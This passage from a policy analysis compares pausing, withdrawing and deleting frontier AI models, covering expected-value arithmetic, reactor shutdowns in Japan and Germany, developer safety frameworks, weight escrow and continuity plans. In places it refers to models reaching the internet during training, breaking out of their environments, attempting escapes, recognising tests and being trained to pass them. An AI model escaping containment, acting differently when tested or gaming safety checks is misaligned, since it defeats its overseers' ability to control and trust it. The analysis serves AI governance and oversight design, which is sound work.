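Withdrawal with deletion is worth 0, so it is better than the pause when 16*q* exceeds 9.2, or *q* exceeds 0.575. At the original loss of 100, the pause would be worth 9.2 − 8*q*, which is still 1.2 when *q* is 1, so deletion could never be better.

A threshold of 0.575 is high, which suggests that deletion is rarely the best choice when the developer can guard the weights. The threshold falls if a safe model is less likely to be restored. With a 50% chance of restoration, the pause is worth 4.6 − 16*q*, and deletion is better once *q* exceeds about 0.29.

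But deletion is worth 0 only if it reaches every copy. If an overlooked copy of an unsafe model does a period's harm with probability *s*, deletion is worth −16*s*. If restoration is certain, deletion then beats the pause only if *q* − *s* exceeds 0.575, meaning that it must lower the chance of harm by more than 57.5 percentage points. Deleting the developer's copy of a widely downloaded model would barely lower that chance.

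### What the calculation leaves out

The example depends heavily on the assumption that a run can't be stopped after the first period. If it can, and if running the model reveals whether it is safe, then running first is worth 1.2 + 9.2 = 10.4, which beats the pause by 1.2, the expected benefit of the first period. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, or learning about a technology by using more of it. Learning by doing is risky in their model because nobody can reverse the technology's spread.

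A model that runs only on its developer's servers is much easier to stop, so developers may learn more from limited use under close monitoring than from a pause. Limited use still exposes people to the first period's harm. At a loss of 200, running first is worth −6.8 + 9.2 = 2.4, and the pause is better again. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher avoided the issue by assuming that information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead. That assumption is reasonable for a forest, but developers often discover a model's faults by using it.

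The result also depends on the probability that the model is unsafe, which nobody knows. At the original loss of 100, running the model is better than a fully informative pause if that probability is below about 4.8 per cent. A developer confident that its model is safe could therefore use the same arithmetic to reject a pause that its critics consider obviously worthwhile. For a new kind of model, there may be no record of similar models to settle the disagreement.

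How much developers learn from a real pause is just as uncertain. Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how productively research does this. In the paper's scenario, a developer that devotes all its computing power to safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the danger. OpenAI's 11-day halt would be far too short for that, but OpenAI was trying to close a security gap, a smaller task than making more capable models safe.

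The example treats the model as the only source of danger. As Gan notes, models already in use can still do harm while their developer pauses work on the next one. Other developers may also release something equivalent before the pause ends. The danger would then exist anyway, and the developer that paused would have lost some of the benefit.

Finally, the calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Suppose the developer receives the whole benefit of 10 but bears only 20 of each loss of 100, while the public bears the rest. Running is then worth 2 × (0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20) = 15.2 to the developer, against 9.2 for the pause. The developer would choose to run, although the pause is better for the developer and the public combined. Using a single total also puts lost revenue and lost lives on the same scale, though many people wouldn't trade one for the other at any fixed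 rate.

### Japan's idled reactors and Germany's closed ones

No completed AI pause has lasted long enough to show what happens when a stop continues for years, but some nuclear reactor shutdowns have. After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japanese utilities idled reactors and kept many of them for possible restart, while Germany closed its reactors permanently and began dismantling them.

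Japan had restarted 15 reactors by 2026, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*. The number 6 reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, restarted in January 2026 after 13 years and 10 months offline. Nuclear output recovered to 101 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026). Recovery is therefore possible even after a very long stop, if the owner keeps the equipment and the law allows it.

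Restarting a reactor is also slow and uncertain. Hokkaido Electric expects to restart its Tomari plant only in 2027. In September 2026, Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after it emerged that the company had falsified data on earthquake resistance. Those reactors were supposed to be idle temporarily but may now never run again. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa faces a different obstacle because its spent fuel pools will be full in about five years, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026).

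Germany disconnected its last three reactors on 15 April 2023. Dismantling them and disposing of the waste will take about 15 years, according to Bell in *Germany's Unnatural Nuclear Selection*. The three plants had produced about 32 terawatt-hours a year, enough for some nine million households, according to ERR's *Endised tippjuhid kutsusid Saksa valitsust üles panema tuumajaamad taas tööle*. Their owners nevertheless shut them down, which is further evidence that companies will comply with a permanent shutdown when they can't hide or move what must be shut down.

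The German closure may still be partly reversible. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers told the government that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Radiant Energy Group, a pro-nuclear think tank, named five reactors that could return, the first in 2031. The think tank recommended halting dismantling immediately and changing the law, and warned that each delay would lose more specialists, according to ParlamentníListy.cz's *Německá chyba, kterou nelze opravit?*. Both groups favour nuclear power, so their estimates may be optimistic.

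The closure also shows that new information helps only if someone uses it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut Germany's gas supply and raised energy prices while the last plants were still running. Germany therefore had time to reconsider before it gave up the option of using them, but it went ahead with the closure. Patrick Graichen, a senior official in the economics ministry at the time, opposed keeping the plants open. Világgazdaság's *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026) reports that he has since said they would have supplied more electricity at fairly low cost. That doesn't prove the closure wrong, because its supporters also wanted to end the risk of accidents and the production of waste.

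The comparison with AI is imperfect. A reactor needs maintenance, fuel and trained staff to remain usable, whereas a developer can store model weights cheaply for years. Dismantling a reactor takes long enough for a government to change its mind partway through, but someone can delete weights in seconds. Closing a reactor also reliably ends its operation because nobody can copy it, while copies of a model may stay in use after its developer withdraws it.

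The biggest difference between pausing a nuclear reactor and pausing a frontier model is that the model loses its value much faster. Electricity from Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant is as useful today as it was in 2012. The reactor there was idle for more than seven times the 22 months between Claude Opus 3's release and retirement. A frontier model brought back after that long might work perfectly but be mainly of historical interest. A long enough pause can therefore cost a developer almost as much as a withdrawal, even if all the model's weights are preserved.

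## Governance arrangements for each kind of measure

A pause can begin quickly if good rules govern how it ends, but most safeguards on a permanent withdrawal have to come before the decision.

### Starting a pause

Whoever has the power to order a pause should decide in advance what will trigger one. When a model is nearly ready for sale, the people in charge have strong reasons to dismiss a worrying test result. A written threshold at least lets outsiders see when they do. The research group SaferAI gives an example in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. xAI's draft safety policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The final policy, published in August, left the thresholds out.

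Nobody can list every danger beforehand, though. Few people would have thought to include "the model puts questions to a public chatbot". A more general rule, that work must stop whenever an assumption behind the developer's safety argument turns out to be false, would catch such cases. OpenAI had assumed that its September model couldn't reach the internet, so learning that it could would have been enough to stop work.

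Someone also has to be able to order the stop within hours, or within minutes for a training run. On 20 September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to halt its run after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a central "Control Room" that stops research jobs from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. But staff also lost time in September because they were unsure whether to stop, and a faster switch doesn't solve that. It would help if a run stopped by default unless a named person decided within a fixed time to let it continue.

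The main objection to letting the person on duty order a stop is the risk of false alarms. During training, these would waste little time. Ten a year, each stopping a run for three hours, would lose the developer 30 hours, or about 0.3 per cent of the year. But mistakenly shutting down a model that hospitals use could hurt people. The person on duty should therefore start with a partial measure where possible, such as moving customers to an older model, and senior staff should have to confirm the stop within a few days.

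The order needs to specify which models, activities and users it affects and what may be done with the idle chips. Commerce aimed its June order at foreigners but ended up stopping everyone. OpenAI's August stop covered one class of model, and researchers moved most of the chips to other classes. A developer can easily evade a narrow order by retraining a stopped model slightly and renaming it, but a broad order halts harmless work. One solution is to define the stop by the dangerous activity, as Anthropic did when it paused its higher-risk RL environments.

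### Ending a pause

A government's pause order should lapse after a fixed period unless officials make a new finding, as the FRONTIER Act would require. Otherwise the pause continues for as long as officials do nothing. The danger may outlast the deadline, and a developer could stall until the order runs out, so some restrictions on the model could remain for a time after the order lapses. A company's own pause needs an expiry date much less. The company loses money during the pause, so it is more likely to restart too early than too late, and a fixed date would give it an excuse to restart early.

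Restart conditions give the developer a target, and publishing them lets others check whether it has met them. OpenAI met the Garante's first seven conditions in 17 days, whereas Anthropic had no such list in June. The conditions should be measurable where possible, but SaferAI found no developer that had set a numerical limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

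Measurable conditions are better at ruling out common failures than rare disasters. Suppose a condition requires fewer than 1 per cent of jailbreak attempts to succeed. Testers would need to see 299 independent attempts fail in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the condition was met. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the probability of such a run would be 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, they would need almost 30,000 failed attempts in a row. Automated testing can manage that for a jailbreak, but not for an escape that a model attempts once in many millions of tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use.

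A developer might train its model to pass the published test without making it any safer. Regulators can reduce this risk by publishing the condition but keeping the test questions secret.

A developer shouldn't decide alone whether to restart, as OpenAI did in August and October. But few outsiders understand these systems well, most need the companies' cooperation to examine a model, and a slow review delays safe work. Companies can also suppress what outsiders find. SaferAI assessed twelve developers on whether they had committed not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and gave all of them zero.

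According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could usefully write common conditions for restarting paused systems, but it would be a poor judge of the three companies' own restarts unless they gave up control of it.

A staged return limits the damage if the repair doesn't work. Commerce let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the rest of its controls. The first stage may reveal little about whether the repair works, because trusted customers have no reason to attack the model. It also gives those customers a head start on their competitors. The developer should keep running its own attacks on the model during this stage, and whoever chooses the early users should publish the selection criteria.

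### What developers have promised

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published frameworks describing how they will manage catastrophic risks. SaferAI scored these on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency. A company scored 0 per cent on any criterion its framework didn't mention, and lost marks for phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent, and the median was 18.

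One criterion is a clear policy to put development on hold if a company can't achieve the safeguards it needs. Four companies shared the top score of 50 per cent, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less.

| Developer | Promise | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | Pause training of more capable models, and remove a model from use as a last resort | Weaker wording for models already in use |
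| OpenAI | Halt development at the "Critical" level | Nothing about removing a model from use |
| Meta | Stop development if its safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables a threat |
| xAI | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Leaves the decision to xAI's discretion |

Meta's condition could cancel its promise whenever a rival already offers an equally dangerous model.

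The scores are based on published promises and may not match what companies do. OpenAI stopped far more in 2026 than its framework required, while xAI released Grok 4 without the promised report on test results. SaferAI also checked only whether a framework described a process, without judging the quality of that process. It had a possible conflict of interest because it had helped write the framework of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates that ranked third.

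Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. They had thought more about who makes that decision than about what would force them to stop. The law may encourage them to be vague about stopping. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and a promise only to consider doing something is hard to violate.

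### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical work, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

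Specifying safeguards is a weak condition for restarting, because it only requires describing them. Other passages require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting it, eleven days after finding that its Astra model might have reached that level for hacking. OpenAI had stopped any Astra work that didn't meet its new security standard and let the rest continue. This is consistent with the framework if the new standard counts as the specified safeguards, but OpenAI was still writing that standard during the weeks it was needed.

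The framework also contains no instruction to halt when a model breaks out of its environment. If safeguards don't work as expected, OpenAI promises only to check the information and review the safeguards. The stops in July and September went further and depended on the judgement of the people in charge at the time.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. This arrangement is fast, which helps when starting a pause, but it leaves the decision to restart with the people most responsible for releasing products on time.

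OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, conclude that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause makes some sense because strict safeguards achieve less when a similarly dangerous model is available elsewhere, but OpenAI could still be unsafe while being more protective than a careless rival.

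OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version of the framework. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet Californian and European law. The new document covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still "the foundation" of its approach.

### Safety cases before training

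OpenAI is trying to fill some of these gaps with safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses a structured argument and evidence to show that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly describes arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

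In a safety case, an AI developer can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that it is unlikely to try to cause harm. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't damage outside systems during training. The developer could support this by showing that the model has no route to the internet and that monitors would catch an attempt to find one. A safety case is useful for deciding on a restart because it sets out these assumptions separately, so investigators can see after an incident which ones failed and what else depended on them.

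On 28 September 2026, during its 11-day halt, OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines also cover how to run the training:

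- Several senior managers review the safety case, and each can veto the run. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president.
- Managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- The developer can trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models.
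- The developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- The developer tracks whether models recognise that they are being tested, and sets levels at which this blocks further work.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes rules for managers, alerts and tracing, and The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes records and tracking. The tracing rule would make it easier to decide what a stop should cover, because a paused model may already have influenced several other models.

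The rule on alerts wouldn't necessarily have stopped the September run, because a reviewer did acknowledge that alert. A better rule would require someone to approve continuing the run.

The vetoes are an improvement on a single decision by the chief executive. If three managers each independently had an even chance of spotting a flawed safety case, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But the managers read the same report, work for the same company and probably own shares in it, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

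The guidelines covered only RL training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a wider system in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI says it has now introduced safety cases. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions, which leaves unclear when the group must do so. Mowshowitz doubted that the September proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

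OpenAI has since suggested that all leading developers adopt shared checks. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a weak source because it is an AI-assisted summary, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed capability limits. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the capability limit or the requirements for passing the check.

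### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Anthropic presented its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had eased its rules to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

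Under the earlier policy, if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own contribution to the risk would be small. The new version also applies this reasoning to pausing. If a careful developer stops alone and a careless one takes its place, the public may be no safer and the careful developer will have less influence.

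SaferAI warns that standards could fall across the industry if developers measure risk against their competitors. Promises that bind a company only while it is ahead also lapse when competitors are level, which is when each is most tempted to take risks. Anthropic would presumably decide for itself whether its lead was significant.

The condition could still matter when one company is clearly ahead. In September, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had such a lead and urged it to release no new top-level model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone else caught up. Anthropic did delay its next pretraining run in November. A company can therefore pause without an unconditional promise, but if it has made no such promise, nobody can accuse it of breaking its word if it carries on.

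### Withdrawing a model permanently

Reasonable suspicion is enough to justify a short pause. To withdraw a model for good, a regulator should have clear evidence that it is dangerous and that no available repair or restriction would make it safe enough. Such evidence may arrive only after a disaster, which is a serious problem if the model stays in use until the case is proved. If a pause remains in force during the proceedings, the higher standard delays only the irreversible withdrawal.

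The developer should have a hearing at which it can see and challenge the evidence, and then the right to appeal to a court. If some of the evidence is secret, a judge can examine it privately. A rich company could drag this process out for years, but the delay does the public little harm while the model is off. Nobody should delete the weights before the appeal ends, because a court can't restore them afterwards.

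Users need notice so that they can test a replacement and move their work. Anthropic's 60 days' notice seems a reasonable minimum for an ordinary retirement. If a model is dangerous, however, that notice would give attackers 60 days to exploit it and rivals the same time to distil it. In that case, the developer should end general access at once, keep customers' stored data available, and continue running the model only under supervision and only for customers whose work protects lives.

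Inspectors have to keep checking after a withdrawal, since a developer with a hidden copy could restart the system years later. They can't prove that no copy exists, and frequent inspections are expensive. Occasional unannounced inspections cost less and still leave a cheating developer at risk of being caught. Employees may be a better source of information. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic let staff report violations anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation, although the policy covered only breaches of the company's own rules. A withdrawal order could give staff a similar way to report violations to the regulator.

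### Escrow or deletion

A withdrawal order should also specify what happens to the weights. The developer can keep them, delete them, or put them in escrow, meaning independent parties hold something the developer needs in order to use them.

| | Developer keeps the weights | Escrow | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restart the model | The developer | The escrow holders acting together | Nobody, if no copy survives |
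| Evidence for investigators | Preserved | Preserved | Lost |
| Main risk | A secret restart or theft | Collusion, or lost keys | No way to correct a mistake |
| Best suited to | Ordinary retirement | A dangerous model that might become safe to use | Models built on wrongly obtained data, or too dangerous to store |

The simplest form of escrow is to encrypt the weights and divide the key. A standard mathematical method can split a key among five holders so that any three can reconstruct it together, while any two learn nothing about it. The holders might be a court, a regulator, a university, a foreign government and the developer.

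If each of five holders has a 10 per cent chance of losing its part, the probability that at least three parts survive is 99.1 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single holder. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance of stealing each part, the probability of getting three or more is 0.9 per cent. Both figures are correct only if the losses or thefts are independent. Five holders who used the same storage company, for example, might lose everything at once.

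Escrow, like deletion, doesn't work if the developer has kept an unencrypted copy. It also doesn't affect copies of an open-weight model that other people hold. But if the developer has given up its only copies, escrow removes most of the danger and keeps the evidence, so deletion adds fairly little safety.

Deletion is still the right remedy in some cases. The FTC ordered Everalbum to destroy its models because the company had no right to what it had built from people's photographs, and escrow would have preserved those models. A government might also reasonably refuse to keep a model whose main use is designing weapons if it trusts no group of holders to guard the model.

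Escrow could also support Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its retired models, because outside holders could keep them after a bankruptcy.

### When a pause becomes permanent

An official who renews a pause every few months may never have to justify a permanent withdrawal, even though keeping the system offline for a year could cost the developer almost as much.

One remedy is to limit the total length of a temporary stop. After six months, for instance, the government might have to either meet the standard of proof for permanent withdrawal at a full hearing or let the model return under restrictions. Officials might then seek permanent withdrawal too early, for fear of losing control when the time runs out. A court could reduce that pressure by granting one extension when a specific test or repair is nearly finished.

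This limit would suit government orders better than a company's own pause, because the public has little reason to force a developer to resume risky research. But a developer should announce when it no longer expects to resume. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI's quarantine of the research model from the Hugging Face incident is a pause or a withdrawal.

### When a withdrawn model comes back

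A withdrawal can also end without an announcement. A developer could offer the same weights under another name, train them a little further and call the result a new model, or use the old model to train a new one. None of these steps has to be dishonest. OpenAI said openly that it hoped to reuse the base of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public still can't tell whether GPT-6.2 came from it.

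A public register of models withdrawn for safety reasons would help. It would state why each model was withdrawn and who holds its weights. The developer would have to give notice before using those weights again, including as the starting point or teacher for another model. The tracing that OpenAI proposes to do internally would provide most of the necessary records.

Developers will object that a register reveals trade secrets, so it could keep technical details confidential and publish only which models derive from which. They will also object that after enough retraining a model has little in common with the original. This is harder to answer because there is no agreed measure of how different two models are. A practical rule would be to test the new model for the fault that led to the withdrawal, however much the developer has changed it.

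Companies can also reverse a withdrawal by changing the policy behind it. SaferAI found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Published change logs would make such revisions easier to notice.

### Continuity plans

A sudden stop is more dangerous if customers have no substitute. A continuity plan sets out how an organisation will keep working when a model it uses becomes unavailable. The plan should start with a list of what depends on the model, including suppliers' software that may use it without the organisation's knowledge.

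Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to draft 600 discharge letters a day, and a doctor needs 12 minutes to write one by hand (these figures are invented). Without the model, the letters take 120 hours, or 15 people working eight-hour shifts. If an older model can draft 450 of them adequately, the other 150 take staff 30 hours, or about four people's shifts. The hospital can plan for four extra people, but it probably couldn't find 15 overnight, so it would also need to decide beforehand which letters could wait.

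The backup should come from a different developer and preferably run on a different cloud, because an order or technical fault may affect everything one company offers. A firm can check that the backup still works by sending it a small share of ordinary requests, perhaps 5 per cent. A small clinic may not be able to afford two systems, but its software supplier could maintain one backup for many clinics. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines offers more protection because nobody can switch it off remotely, but this also means nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

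Some organisations have no good substitute for a model that is stopped, as users of Mythos 5 found in June. Government agencies could help developers draw up the list of approved users that O'Brien and colleagues describe, so that these organisations keep supervised access during a partial stop. The list can become a loophole, because customers have a reason to claim they are essential. Organisations on the list should therefore have to show that they have looked for an alternative, and their exemption should end when they find one.

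Plans also need rehearsal. NVIDIA's safety framework commits it to regular safety drills, while OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in 2025 in favor of testing its safeguards continuously. OpenAI's automatic halt didn't work when the company needed it in September, and a drill might have revealed the fault earlier. A hospital can run its own drill by switching the model off for an hour on a quiet afternoon.
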